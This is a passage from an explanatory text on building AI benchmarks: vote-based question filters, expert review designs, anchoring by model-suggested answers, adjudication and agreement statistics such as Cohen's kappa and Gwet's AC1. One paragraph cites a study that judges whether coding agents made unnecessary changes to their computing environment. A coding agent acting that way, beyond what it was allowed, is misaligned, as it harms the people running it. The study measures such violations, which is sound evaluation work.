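The choice of models for the filter also affects the scores. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied filters that keep a question if fewer than a set number of models solve it. A model's vote matters only when one more correct answer would remove the question. The filter then drops the question if the model solves it and keeps it otherwise, so a model's own vote can never raise its score, as long as the benchmark scores the same answers used for voting.

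In Li's simulations with the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, having a vote lowered a model's score by an average of 4.07 points in a panel of eight, but only 0.39 points in a panel of 96. Some of the drop remained when Li scored different answers from those used in the vote. With eight voters, a model lost 1.24 points on versions of the tasks with a different prompt format.

An agreement filter has the opposite effect. On every question that InData kept, each voter's program either returned the reference answer or crashed, so those programs would get nearly perfect scores. K and colleagues avoided this by testing only open-source models, none of which had voted. CITBench, however, ranks five of its six voters. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote the candidate tasks, came first in the main test. That may be because it is a strong model, but the published ranking can't rule out an advantage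 from the filter.

### What a builder should publish

The most basic information to report is the number of questions before and after each filter, broken down by difficulty or question type. InData's table does this for its only filter, so readers can see its yield fall from 82% to 54%. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark about judgement in long tasks, gives counts for a longer process. Of 4,657 candidates, 1,809 met the question generator's criteria, 729 of those were not trivially easy, and 502 remained after a check that the evidence settled the answer. The paper also lists how many questions of each type the generator proposed and how many are in the released benchmark.

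A person should check a random sample of the discarded questions, because counting them doesn't show whether they were any good. For *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), an annotator marked the original labels of 500 random items with inconsistent model answers as correct, wrong or ambiguous. If more than half of a dataset's labels were correct, the researchers went back to the remaining items instead of abandoning them all. For *XYBench* (2026), two authors checked 100 decisions by an automatic filter, half of them exclusions, and agreed with the filter 93% of the time on average.

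Checking a sample of 100 discarded questions is enough for a useful estimate. In the invented set of 1,000 questions, requiring unanimity discards 450. If experts check 100 of these and find that 62 have one clear answer, the builder can estimate that the rule removed about 280 good questions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 235 to 320. Reporting how many of the other 38 were ambiguous, unanswerable or otherwise faulty would help with writing better questions next time.

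Li also recommends naming the models that voted, stating the rule and how it handles ties, and keeping each model's result on every question. If the builder publishes these results and the discarded questions, other researchers can apply a looser or stricter rule and see whether the ranking changes.

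## How two experts review an answer

Questions that pass a majority vote usually go to two experts. Papers often use "double annotation" for any review by two people, whether each expert answers the question independently or checks an answer they are shown. These are quite different procedures, and the clinic's 24 passed under the second.

### The two designs, step by step

Both designs start with written guidelines. For the clinic, these would state how to treat blank cells, how many decimals to give and what to do with a question that has two reasonable readings. The experts then practise on questions outside the benchmark, compare results and improve the guidelines. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), for example, the five students who labelled sentences trained for two months and settled their differences on the practice sentences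 in group meetings.

After training, the designs diverge.

| Step | Independent annotation | Verification of a shown answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert receives | The question and the data | The question, the data and a proposed answer, often with its program |
| The builder hides | Any proposed answer and the other expert's answer | The other expert's verdict and, ideally, who or what wrote the answer |
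| Each expert | Works out an answer or reports that the question has none | Accepts, rejects or edits the answer |
| The builder compares | Two answers | Two verdicts and any edits |
| Agreement means | Two people separately reached the same answer | Two people made the same judgement about one answer |
| If they disagree | Adjudication | Adjudication |

Independent annotation would probably have caught the clinic error. An expert who opens the table in a spreadsheet and uses its average function gets 30, because that function skips empty cells. If the other expert counted the blanks as zero and got 24, the mismatch would at least have sent the question to adjudication. The BIRD database benchmark used a similar design, described as double-blind.

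Verification is more common because it takes less time. An expert can read a ten-line program in a minute or two, while writing one may take half an hour. Verification also suits long answers, which two people would never word identically. But an expert may check only that the program works as it appears to, and so accept 24 from a program that treats blanks as zero without asking whether it should treat them that way.

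A third option combines the designs. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset about what a text reveals about its writer, annotators made their own judgement before seeing a model's output. This kept their first judgement independent but still let them use the output to find oversights. In one case, the model correctly applied the label "vegetarian" to an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", a label the annotators had missed.

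### The pull of a suggested answer

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their judgements towards a value they have already seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974 in experiments on numerical estimates. Later studies found it in experts too, although to a lesser degree.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strongly a language model's suggestions affect annotators. They had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations by theme, with five people per excerpt. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and others saw none. A majority of the five chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without seeing the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw them. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, so the suggestions also made the annotators look much more consistent.

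The researchers then graded GPT-4 against each set of majority labels. The model was unchanged, but its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was two thirds higher with the assisted labels (0.79) than with the unassisted ones (0.47). These were subjective labels by non-experts, and Schroeder and colleagues point out that specialists might resist suggestions better. Some of the suggestions may also have improved the labels.

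Suggestions can mislead people on factual tasks too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction for each figure they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them, presumably because accepting took less work. Participants who were skeptical of AI found more errors than those who favored automation. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect.

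A benchmark builder can easily create the same incentive by accident. If "accept" takes one click and "reject" requires a corrected program, tired experts will accept more answers. Asking for a reason or a short calculation with every verdict, including acceptances, would make the effort more equal.

### Trained annotators with a parser's draft

Berzak and colleagues studied anchoring in people with much more training. Their annotators labeled each word in a sentence with its part of speech, the word it depends on and its relation to that word, such as subject or object. A parser is a program that does this automatically, and in many projects people correct a parser's draft instead of starting from scratch.

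The experiment used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned the five annotators to these roles:

1. One person annotated the sentence from scratch.
2. A second person reviewed and corrected that annotation.
3. A third corrected the draft of a parser called Turbo.
4. A fourth corrected the draft of another parser, RBG.
5. The fifth compared the three finished versions wherever they differed, without knowing which was which.

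The reviewers did not know whether a draft came from a person or a parser. The process produced three answer keys for the same sentences. The researchers scored both parsers against each key by the share of words for which the parser found both the right connection and the right relation.

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Written and reviewed by people | 82.3% | 82.1% |
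| Turbo's draft, corrected by a person | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's draft, corrected by a person | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human key, but each clearly outscored the other against the key made from its own draft. Each parser also scored higher against the other's key than against the human key, because the drafts shared some labels that a person starting from scratch would not have chosen.

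The fifth annotators preferred the human key in 57% to 64% of the cases where it differed from a parser-based one. The comparison slightly favors the human key, because two people had worked on it and only one on each of the others. The second person's work could account for some of the preference, but it can't explain why each parser did best on the key based on its own draft, since one person had corrected each draft.

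The preference for the human labels was 74% to 85% when a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser proposed, but 52% to 58% when both parsers had proposed the same label. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest having people review the labels on which several parsers agree and annotate everything else from scratch. A benchmark builder could do the same with model-written answers by showing experts the unanimous ones and hiding the disputed ones. This would save time, but it gives the least protection against errors that the models share.

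Drafts also raise agreement between annotators. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by the makers of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically labelled text. Annotators agreed on 92.8% of parts of speech when working from scratch and on 96.5% when correcting a program's output, so the draft roughly halved their disagreements. Some of that gain may reflect better labels, since a draft can prevent careless slips, and the Penn Treebank researchers also judged the corrected labels to be more accurate. But annotators also count as agreeing when they both miss the same error in the draft.

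To measure agreement without this effect, Berzak and colleagues had two people annotate each of 300 newspaper sentences from scratch. They agreed on 94.8% of the parts of speech and 88.3% of the full grammatical labels. Two more people then each reviewed one of the two versions, and agreement rose to 95.7% and 90.3%. Because the versions stayed separate, the increase came from correcting slips, not from working on a shared draft.

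### GPQA's writers and validators

GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions used in several of the voting studies, is an influential earlier example of expert validation. Rein and colleagues described its procedure in 2023. An expert in biology, physics or chemistry wrote a multiple-choice question and explained the answer. A second expert in the same field tried to answer it, then read the explanation and suggested improvements. The writer revised the question, and a third expert answered the new version. Finally, three skilled people from other fields tried to answer it with full access to the web, spending more than half an hour on average.

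The experts chose the writer's answer 65% of the time and the non-experts 34%, where guessing would give 25%. The experts' figure rises to 74% excluding clear mistakes they later recognised.

The experts matched the key on 65% of answers, which they gave before seeing it. The adjustment to 74% relies on their opinion after reading the writer's explanation, which could have anchored them. The remaining 26% isn't the key's error rate, because an expert in one branch of chemistry can fail a question about another. A disagreement on such hard questions shows that something needs checking, but not whether the writer or the validator is wrong.

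The popular Diamond subset consists of questions that, with some exceptions, both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection probably removed many faulty questions, but it also partly explains the high expert accuracy on Diamond. That accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the answer key is correct than the same accuracy on an unfiltered set would be.

### Labelled answers in Delulu, hidden sources in EngTrace

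Three software engineers reviewed *Delulu*, a benchmark of faulty code completions, by checking completions that were already labelled. For each pair, they saw the surrounding code and two completions, one labelled correct and the other hallucinated. They could accept the pair, reject it or edit the faulty completion. Of 1,957 pairs, they accepted 1,744 (89%) unchanged, edited 207 and rejected 6 (0.3%).

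There is good reason to believe that the rejection rate was low because nearly all the pairs were sound, not because the reviewers seldom questioned the labels. The builders had already run both versions of the code and confirmed that the correct one worked and the faulty one raised the expected error. The experts mainly had to judge whether the faulty completion was plausible, and they evidently read closely enough to improve one in ten. The same rejection rate would be much less reassuring for an answer like the clinic's 24, because running the program can't show whether that answer is right.

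*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) describes an expert review of EngTrace, a benchmark of engineering problems and worked solutions generated from 150 templates. Three experts in each of five branches of engineering reviewed the 30 templates in their branch. For each template, an expert had to solve one problem by hand before the software would show the stored solution, which makes it easier to tell careful review from routine approval. Of the 504 hand-worked answers that could be compared, 459 matched the stored answer to within 1%, and 44 of the 45 mismatches ended in a rejection.

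The researchers also mixed four deliberately faulty templates into each expert's set. The experts knew that some templates were faulty but not which ones. Each of the fifteen experts rejected all four. This is good evidence that they would notice a wrong constant, unit, sign or printed result, the kinds of fault that the researchers had planted, but it doesn't show that they would notice an ambiguous question. Among the real templates, a majority of the experts rejected 15 of the 147 that a panel of three language models had passed.

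A separate study tested EngTrace's automatic grader. Fifteen experts, again three per branch, labelled 300 responses from five language models. An opaque code replaced each model's name, so an expert couldn't go easier on a model with a good reputation. The experts judged each step of the reasoning, each intermediate result and the final answer. Three further rounds followed:

- The experts wrote a reason for each of the 1,042 labels that marked a step as incorrect.
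- Each expert labelled seven responses a second time, without seeing the earlier labels.
- A blind adjudication settled the 255 steps on which the experts had split.

The second round tests whether an expert agrees with their own earlier judgement, which a comparison between two people can't show. Cohen's kappa, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.828 between an expert's two passes. A related kappa for three or more people was 0.966 for final answers but 0.781 for individual steps. Reporting only the final-answer figure would make the step labels look more reliable than they are.

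Hiding the source of a response does not remove anchoring, because the experts still read the response before judging it. Solving the problem before reading the response protects against anchoring but takes much more time.

### How much of the data an agreement figure covers

AXIOMBench tests whether language models can judge the quality of code. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.967 for the benchmark's labels, based on two experts who scored a sample of 196 programs. Another expert, with 14 years of programming experience, had reviewed all 1,962 programs in 14 hours. That is about 25 seconds per program, and the programs average 58 lines.

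The labels are scores from 0 to 5, spread almost evenly, so a kappa of 0.967 means that the two experts differed on only five or six of the 196 programs. That is impressive, and a random sample of this size is large enough to estimate how consistently people apply the scoring rules. But only one person judged each of the other 1,766 programs. If the main expert became careless after hours of scoring, agreement between two other people on a tenth of the programs would not reveal it. Comparing the main expert's scores with theirs on the sample would be a more direct check.

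Twenty-five seconds is a more reasonable review time than it may seem, because most of the programs were altered versions of good ones and automatic tests had already established whether they worked. The expert compared the two versions and decided how much repair the altered one needed. The expert changed the proposed score for 27% of the programs, so the review was not simply approval.

Anchoring is still likely, because the expert saw the list of alterations that a model had been told to make. Each type of alteration has a maximum score, and the program proposes the lowest maximum on the list. An expert who knows the rules can therefore work out the proposed score. If the two experts in the agreement study saw the same list, it would have biased both towards the same score.

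Agreement figures can also come from the easiest part of a dataset. For *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), two language models marked errors in 3,872 pieces of reasoning about sound recordings. Two people then annotated every piece that had passed a quality check and on which the models disagreed, but people reviewed only a random sample of 200 pieces on which the models agreed completely. The two reviewers agreed on more than 95% of the error positions in that sample, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the models' labels are reliable for pieces on which the models agree completely.

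But agreement between the reviewers mostly shows that these pieces were easy to judge consistently. To validate the models' labels, one would need to know how often the reviewers changed them. The agreement rate also can't be assumed to hold for the pieces on which the models disagreed, since those are probably harder for people too. The reviewers belonged to the research team, so they knew the rules better than outsiders would but may have shared the team's assumptions.

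### Settling disagreements

The usual ways to resolve a disagreement are to bring in a third expert, have the two experts discuss it, or delete the question. Each produces a different answer key. Suppose two experts independently answer 200 questions and agree on 170, but their shared answer is wrong on 6 of those. Of the other 30, one of the two experts is right on 24, and 6 are ambiguous.

- **Third expert.** A third person answers the 30 questions alone, and the builder keeps an answer if two of the three match. The third person might confirm the right answer on 18 of the 24, repeat the wrong one on 2 and give a new answer on 4. On the ambiguous questions, the third answer might match one of the others in 3 cases.
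- **Discussion.** The two experts explain their answers to each other. They might agree on the right answer for 22 of the 24 and realise that the other 6 are ambiguous, so the builder rewords them.
- **Deletion.** The builder removes all 30.

| Method | Questions kept | Wrong or ambiguous | Key error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 193 | 11 | 5.7% |
| Discussion | 200 | 8 | 4.0% |
| Deletion | 170 | 6 | 3.5% |

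Deletion gives the lowest error rate here but discards 24 questions that had a right answer, and these are likely to be among the harder ones. Discussion does well because the experts in this invented example are good at it. In practice, the more senior or confident expert may win the argument, and no one could tell from the written record. A third expert who works alone avoids that pressure but can only supply another answer, whereas a discussion may reveal why the first two disagreed. If one clinic expert says "I counted the blanks as zero", the builder can correct the guidelines and recheck every question with blanks.

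None of the three methods corrects the 6 wrong answers on which the experts agreed, because nobody looks at those questions again. Checking a random sample of the answers they agreed on is the only way to estimate how many are wrong.

AudioProcessBench uses a third annotator, keeps a label that two of the three share, and drops the item if all three differ. EngTrace instead revises faulty templates and returns them to the same three experts until all of them approve, which took six rounds. This takes a lot of expert time, but it fixes ambiguous wording that a vote among experts would leave in place.

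### Why kappa comes before adjudication

Agreement is informative only if the experts could have disagreed. Once they have settled every disagreement, their labels are identical and kappa is 1, whether they first disagreed on 2% of the questions or 40%. Deleting the disputed questions before calculating kappa has the same effect.

In EngTrace's first round of review, the experts unanimously approved 85% of the 150 templates, and at least one expert rejected each of the other 22. By the end of the sixth round, they had unanimously approved all 150. Because templates needed unanimous approval to be admitted, the first-round figure, not the final one, measures how consistently the experts judged them. Gull and colleagues report agreement from the first round, before the experts had discussed any template with each other.

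Builders therefore need to save each expert's original answers before anyone compares them. Comparing an expert with the finished key instead of with the other expert also inflates agreement. In the 200-question example, the two experts agree on 85% of the questions. If an adjudicator settles each of the 30 disputes by picking one expert's answer, the experts will match the finished key on 92.5% of the questions on average, because each pick matches one of them.

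## How Cohen's kappa is calculated and why it can mislead

Two experts who give the same verdict on 90% of a benchmark's answers may both have checked carefully, or they may both have accepted nearly everything. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to account for agreement that could occur by chance. Kappa compares how often the experts agree with how often they would agree if each gave verdicts at random, in the same proportions as their actual verdicts.

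### From a table of counts to kappa

The formula is

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, the share of items that both annotators labeled the same way. Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree, 0 if they agree exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

*ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset about how children work together, gives a real example of a table with balanced labels. Two annotators judged whether a child was collaborating in each of 1,418 instances.

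| | B: collaborating | B: not collaborating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: collaborating | 644 | 59 | 703 |
| A: not collaborating | 38 | 677 | 715 |
| Total | 682 | 736 | 1,418 |

1. The annotators agreed on 644 + 677 = 1,321 instances, so Po = 1,321 / 1,418 = 0.9316.
2. A chose "collaborating" 49.6% of the time and B 48.1%. At random, both would choose it for 0.496 × 0.481 = 23.8% of the instances.
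3. Both would choose "not collaborating" for 0.504 × 0.519 = 26.2%.
4. Adding the two gives Pe = 0.5002.
5. Kappa is (0.9316 − 0.5002) / (1 − 0.5002) = 0.863.

The annotators' agreement is therefore 86% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With more than two labels, chance agreement is calculated the same way, by multiplying the two annotators' frequencies for each label and adding up the products.

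### A kappa that depends on one query

*Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (Khan and Farea, 2026) describes a benchmark of requests to business software, such as creating a purchase order. Khan and Farea generated 251 candidate queries automatically, and two reviewers decided which to keep. The reviewers agreed on 250 of the 251, yet kappa was only 0.665.

One reviewer rejected one query and the other rejected two. Only one table fits these counts.

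| | Second reviewer keeps | Second reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer keeps | 249 | 1 | 250 |
| First reviewer rejects | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 249 | 2 | 251 |

The observed agreement, Po, is 250/251, or 0.99602. The agreement expected by chance, Pe, is (250/251 × 249/251) + (1/251 × 2/251), or 0.98811. Kappa is therefore (0.99602 − 0.98811) / (1 − 0.98811) = 0.665.

Because both reviewers kept nearly every query, they would have agreed on 98.8% of them by chance. That leaves so little room above chance that a single query can change kappa substantially. If both had kept the one query they both rejected, they would still have agreed on 250 of 251, but kappa would have been 0. If they had instead changed only the decision they disagreed on, so that they agreed on all 251, kappa would have been 1.

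The 0.665 is hard to interpret for other reasons too. The second reviewer was a language model, Claude, and both reviewers saw machine-suggested labels, which may have anchored them. Khan and Farea disclose this and describe their result as agreement on corrections, not as independent labelling. The "keep" category also combines queries that a reviewer accepted unchanged with queries that the reviewer revised. The first reviewer accepted 94 and revised 156, while the second accepted 100 and revised 149. A query that one reviewer accepted and the other revised is therefore counted as agreement.

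### The prevalence effect

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described how kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two experts review 100 answers and agree on 90. Of the other ten, each expert accepts five that the other rejects.

| Both accept | Both reject | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
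| 85 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows the same effect with medical data. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Both rated 52 eyes "yes" and one eye "no", and kappa was 0.18. Changing the shared ratings to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised kappa to 0.77, although the examiners still agreed on 53 eyes.

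This makes kappa a poor way to compare reviewers across benchmarks. Suppose two experts each judge 90% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of the answers regardless of how many are sound, but their kappa is 0.64 if half of the answers are sound and only 0.25 if 95% are. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa for pairs of equally accurate evaluators and finds that the effect becomes noticeable once the more common label exceeds about 60%.

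A low kappa can be informative, although researchers often blame it on prevalence and set it aside. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a medical benchmark in Bangla, two raters each approved 95.0% of the question-answer pairs. They agreed on 90.4%, but kappa was −0.011. These figures imply that for every 1,000 pairs, each rater rejected about 50, but they rejected only about two of the same ones. Random rejections would have overlapped on two or three, so the raters' agreement on which pairs were bad was no better than chance.

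BanTMedQA kept only the pairs that both raters approved, so these disagreements made the dataset smaller rather than letting doubtful pairs in. But when two raters reject mostly different pairs, there is little evidence that they were finding the same faults.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from comparing models' verdicts on 200 runs of coding agents with the majority verdict of three people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human verdict 98% of the time on whether the agent had made unnecessary changes to its computing environment, but kappa was −0.01. The paper attributes such low values largely to the rarity of violations. Rarity is only part of the explanation here, because if both figures cover all 200 runs, the model and the human majority never flagged the same run. A single shared violation would have raised kappa to about 0.3.

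Kappa can be high in the same study when the shared labels are more varied. When Gemini 3 Flash judged whether an agent had read the right files, it matched the human verdict on 96.5% of the runs, which is slightly less agreement, but kappa was 0.85.

### The bias effect

Kappa also changes when one annotator uses a label more often than the other. Suppose two experts agree on 60 of 100 answers, accepting 30 and rejecting 30. If each expert accepts half of the 40 disputed answers, each accepts 50 in total, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.20. If the first expert instead accepts all 40 and the second accepts none, their totals are 70 and 30. Chance agreement falls to 0.42, and kappa rises to 0.31.

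For the same observed agreement, kappa can be higher when one expert is consistently more lenient than the other, because experts with different rating habits would agree less often by chance.

Kappa is higher when annotators disagree mostly in one direction than when the same number of disagreements is split evenly, but the difference is often small in practice. In *AStockArena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make financial decisions, two annotators labelled 1,293 records using four categories. They disagreed on 72, and in 67 of these the first chose "coherent" and the second "partially coherent". Overall, the first annotator used "partially coherent" 15 times and the second used it 77 times. Kappa was 0.490, and it would have been about 0.485 if the disagreements had split evenly.

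The lopsided split is still worth reporting because it suggests that the annotators drew the line between the two labels in different places, which kappa alone would not reveal. A builder can fix this with clearer guidelines.

### When everyone uses one label

If one expert accepts every answer, kappa is always 0 unless the other does the same. For example, if the second expert accepts 97 of 100 answers, the two agree on 97%, and chance agreement is (1 × 0.97) + (0 × 0.03), which is also 97%. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harm from AI, reports a kappa of 0.000 for subsets where this happened.

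If both experts accept everything, Po and Pe are both 1 and the formula gives 0/0. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls kappa in this case "undefined, not perfect". The experts agreed on every answer, but the data can't show whether they would have agreed on a bad one.

Published papers handle this case inconsistently. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026), five language models classified prompts as requests for code or for knowledge. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic for three or more annotators. On one set of 320 prompts, all five models chose "code" every time, and the paper reports a kappa of 1.000, although the value should have been undefined. On another set of 473, a few votes differed and kappa was −0.001.

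In a follow-up, *Code as a Weapon* (2026), the same researchers repeated the labelling with five models, four of them new. The majority label was again "code" for every prompt in both sets, so the paper correctly lists kappa between the old and new majority labels as undefined. But the five models did not agree on every prompt. On the set of 320, their average agreement was 98.9% and their kappa was −0.006. Between the two papers, agreement fell by about one percentage point, while the reported kappa fell from 1.000 to below zero.

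Khan and Farea's paper may contain another example. It reports a kappa of 1.000 because the reviewers agreed on all 415 labels on the queries both had kept. If they approved every label, kappa is 0/0 there too, and it would be clearer to report that both reviewers approved all 415 labels than to give a coefficient.

### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in 2008 as an alternative for skewed labels. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For two labels:

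AC1 = (Po − Pg) / (1 − Pg), where Pg = 2q(1 − q)

Here q is the share of items with a given label, averaged over the annotators. With k labels, Pg is the sum of q(1 − q) over all labels, divided by k − 1. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, uses this form because its labels are highly imbalanced.

Kappa and AC1 have the same chance term when labels are balanced. As one label's share approaches 100%, kappa's chance term approaches 1 and AC1's approaches 0.

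| Case | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 accepted and 45 rejected by both | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 85 accepted and 5 rejected by both | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 90 accepted and none rejected by both | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| Khan and Farea's 251 queries | 99.6% | 0.665 | 0.996 |

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical)* explains Gwet's objection that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the labels, including those that annotators gave for good reasons. If nearly all answers are obviously sound, two careful experts will accept nearly all of them, and it seems wrong to treat that agreement as luck.

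*BIRD-History* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses AC1 instead of kappa because most of its candidate tasks were valid. The benchmark asks questions about databases that a model can answer properly only by consulting past queries. Three authors with SQL expertise checked each candidate task. All three agreed on 80% of the tasks, and AC1 was 0.82.

If the verdicts were simply "valid" or "invalid", these two figures are enough to estimate kappa. When three people split two to one, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so average agreement between pairs was 0.80 + 0.20/3, or about 0.87. An AC1 of 0.82 then requires a chance term (Pg) of about 0.26, which means that roughly 15% of the verdicts were "invalid". Fleiss' kappa uses a chance term of 1 − 0.26 = 0.74, so it comes to about 0.5. Zhou and colleagues had a legitimate reason to choose AC1, but it makes the review look much more reliable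 than kappa would.

The main objection to AC1 is that it can be high even when verdicts are random. If two raters each reject 5% of the answers at random, they will agree on about 90.5% of the answers and have an AC1 of about 0.895. BanTMedQA's raters, whose rejections barely overlapped, had nearly the same AC1, 0.894. The paper rightly does not claim high agreement beyond chance.

When labels are very skewed, AC1 also gives little information beyond the observed agreement. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* finds the two values very close when annotators agree on only one of the labels. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* finds that AC1 stayed close to the observed agreement for diagnoses of personality disorders, whether a disorder was common or rare.

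Publishing only the higher of the two coefficients can mislead readers even if both are calculated correctly, so it is better to publish both with the table of counts. Researchers can also calculate agreement on rejections by doubling the number of answers that both experts rejected and dividing by the two experts' combined number of rejections. This gives 2/3, or 67%, for Khan and Farea's queries and about 4% for BanTMedQA. The first figure is based on only three rejections, so it should be published with the counts.

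### More annotators, ordered scores and missing labels

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators who both label every item with unordered categories. Other designs need other statistics.

| Statistic | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more labels per item, the same number for each item, and unordered categories |
| Weighted kappa | Two annotators and ordered scores |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more annotators, missing labels allowed, and unordered, ordered or numerical values |

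To calculate Fleiss' kappa, a researcher finds the share of annotator pairs that agree on each item and averages it over all items. If four of five annotators choose the same label, for example, six of the ten pairs agree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates chance agreement by pooling all the labels, squaring each label's share and adding the squares. Because the shares are pooled across annotators, different people can label different items.

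Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. On a scale from 0 to 5, ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as being as serious as one between 0 and 5. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. Linear weights make the penalty proportional to the difference between the scores, and quadratic weights make it proportional to the square of that difference.

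The choice of weights can change kappa substantially. Suppose two experts use all six scores equally often but always differ by one point (for example, one gives 0 when the other gives 1). Ordinary kappa is −0.20 because their scores never match, but linear weighted kappa is 0.49 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.83. A paper that reports weighted kappa should therefore name the weights and say how often the scores matched exactly.

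Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It suits a large project in which two experts review some answers and three review others. The researcher has to choose how to measure disagreement, for example by treating all mismatches alike or by using the distance between two numbers.

*When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) reports both pairwise and group agreement for three annotators who judged whether hateful posts contained claims worth checking. With three labels, Cohen's kappa for the three pairs was 0.571, 0.506 and 0.485, while alpha for the whole group was 0.537. The pairwise figures are useful because a group average can hide one annotator who often disagrees with the others. When the researchers merged two of the labels, kappa rose for every pair, to between 0.545 and 0.627, even though no annotator had changed a judgement.

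The prevalence effect applies to Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha as well as Cohen's kappa. If almost all the labels are the same, the values of these statistics depend on the few labels that differ.

### What counts as a good kappa

Many papers describe their results with a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's description |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
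| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

The cut-offs are conventions that Landis and Koch did not derive from evidence about how much disagreement a project can tolerate. Other authors draw the lines elsewhere. For example, the statistician Joseph Fleiss called anything above 0.75 excellent. Khan and Farea describe their kappa of 0.665 as "only moderate", although it counts as substantial on Landis and Koch's scale.

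A fixed scale also doesn't account for the mix of labels. The two experts who are each right 90% of the time have "substantial" agreement when half of the answers are sound, but only "fair" agreement when 95% are. A benchmark builder could get a higher rating just by adding obviously bad answers to the review.

Some papers apply the same descriptions to AC1, which makes even less sense when the labels are skewed. By that standard, the two people who reject 5% of the answers at random have "almost perfect" agreement.

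### How precise a kappa is

A kappa from a small sample can be far from the value that a larger sample would give. A simple approximation for its standard error with n items is

SE = √(Po(1 − Po) / n) / (1 − Pe)

An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below kappa to 1.96 above it. For the balanced example with 90% agreement and 50 answers, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) / 0.5, or 0.085. The interval is therefore 0.80 ± 0.17.

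| Labels | Kappa | Interval with 50 answers | Interval with 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 90% agreement | 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.97 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Skewed, 90% agreement | 0.44 | −0.02 to 0.91 | 0.30 to 0.59 |

The experts agree equally often in both rows, but the skewed labels make the interval almost three times as wide. To estimate kappa to within 0.05, a builder would need about 550 answers with the balanced labels and about 4,300 with the skewed ones. If bad answers are rare, it may be more practical to add some known bad ones to the review, as EngTrace did, and report separately how many the experts caught.

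The approximation fails when almost all labels are the same. For Khan and Farea's queries, it gives an interval from 0.01 to 1.32, although kappa can't exceed 1. The usual alternative is a bootstrap, which draws many new samples of 251 queries from the original 251, allowing repeats, and calculates kappa for each. But about 37% of these samples would omit the one query that both reviewers rejected, making kappa 0 or undefined. Another 23% would include that query but omit the one the reviewers disagreed on, making kappa 1.

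Young and Moody's first paper, for example, reports a kappa of −0.001 with a bootstrap interval from −0.003 to 1.000. The interval presumably reaches 1.000 because samples without a dissenting vote counted as perfect agreement. An interval this wide is a good reason to report the counts instead of kappa.

### Verdicts are not answers

Kappa works best with a small, fixed set of labels, but the answers to data-analysis questions are usually numbers, tables or text. Suppose two experts independently answer 100 questions, each with a different numerical answer, and 85 of their answers match. Treating each number as a label would give a chance agreement of about 1%, so correcting for it would give a kappa of about 0.85, almost the same as the match rate.

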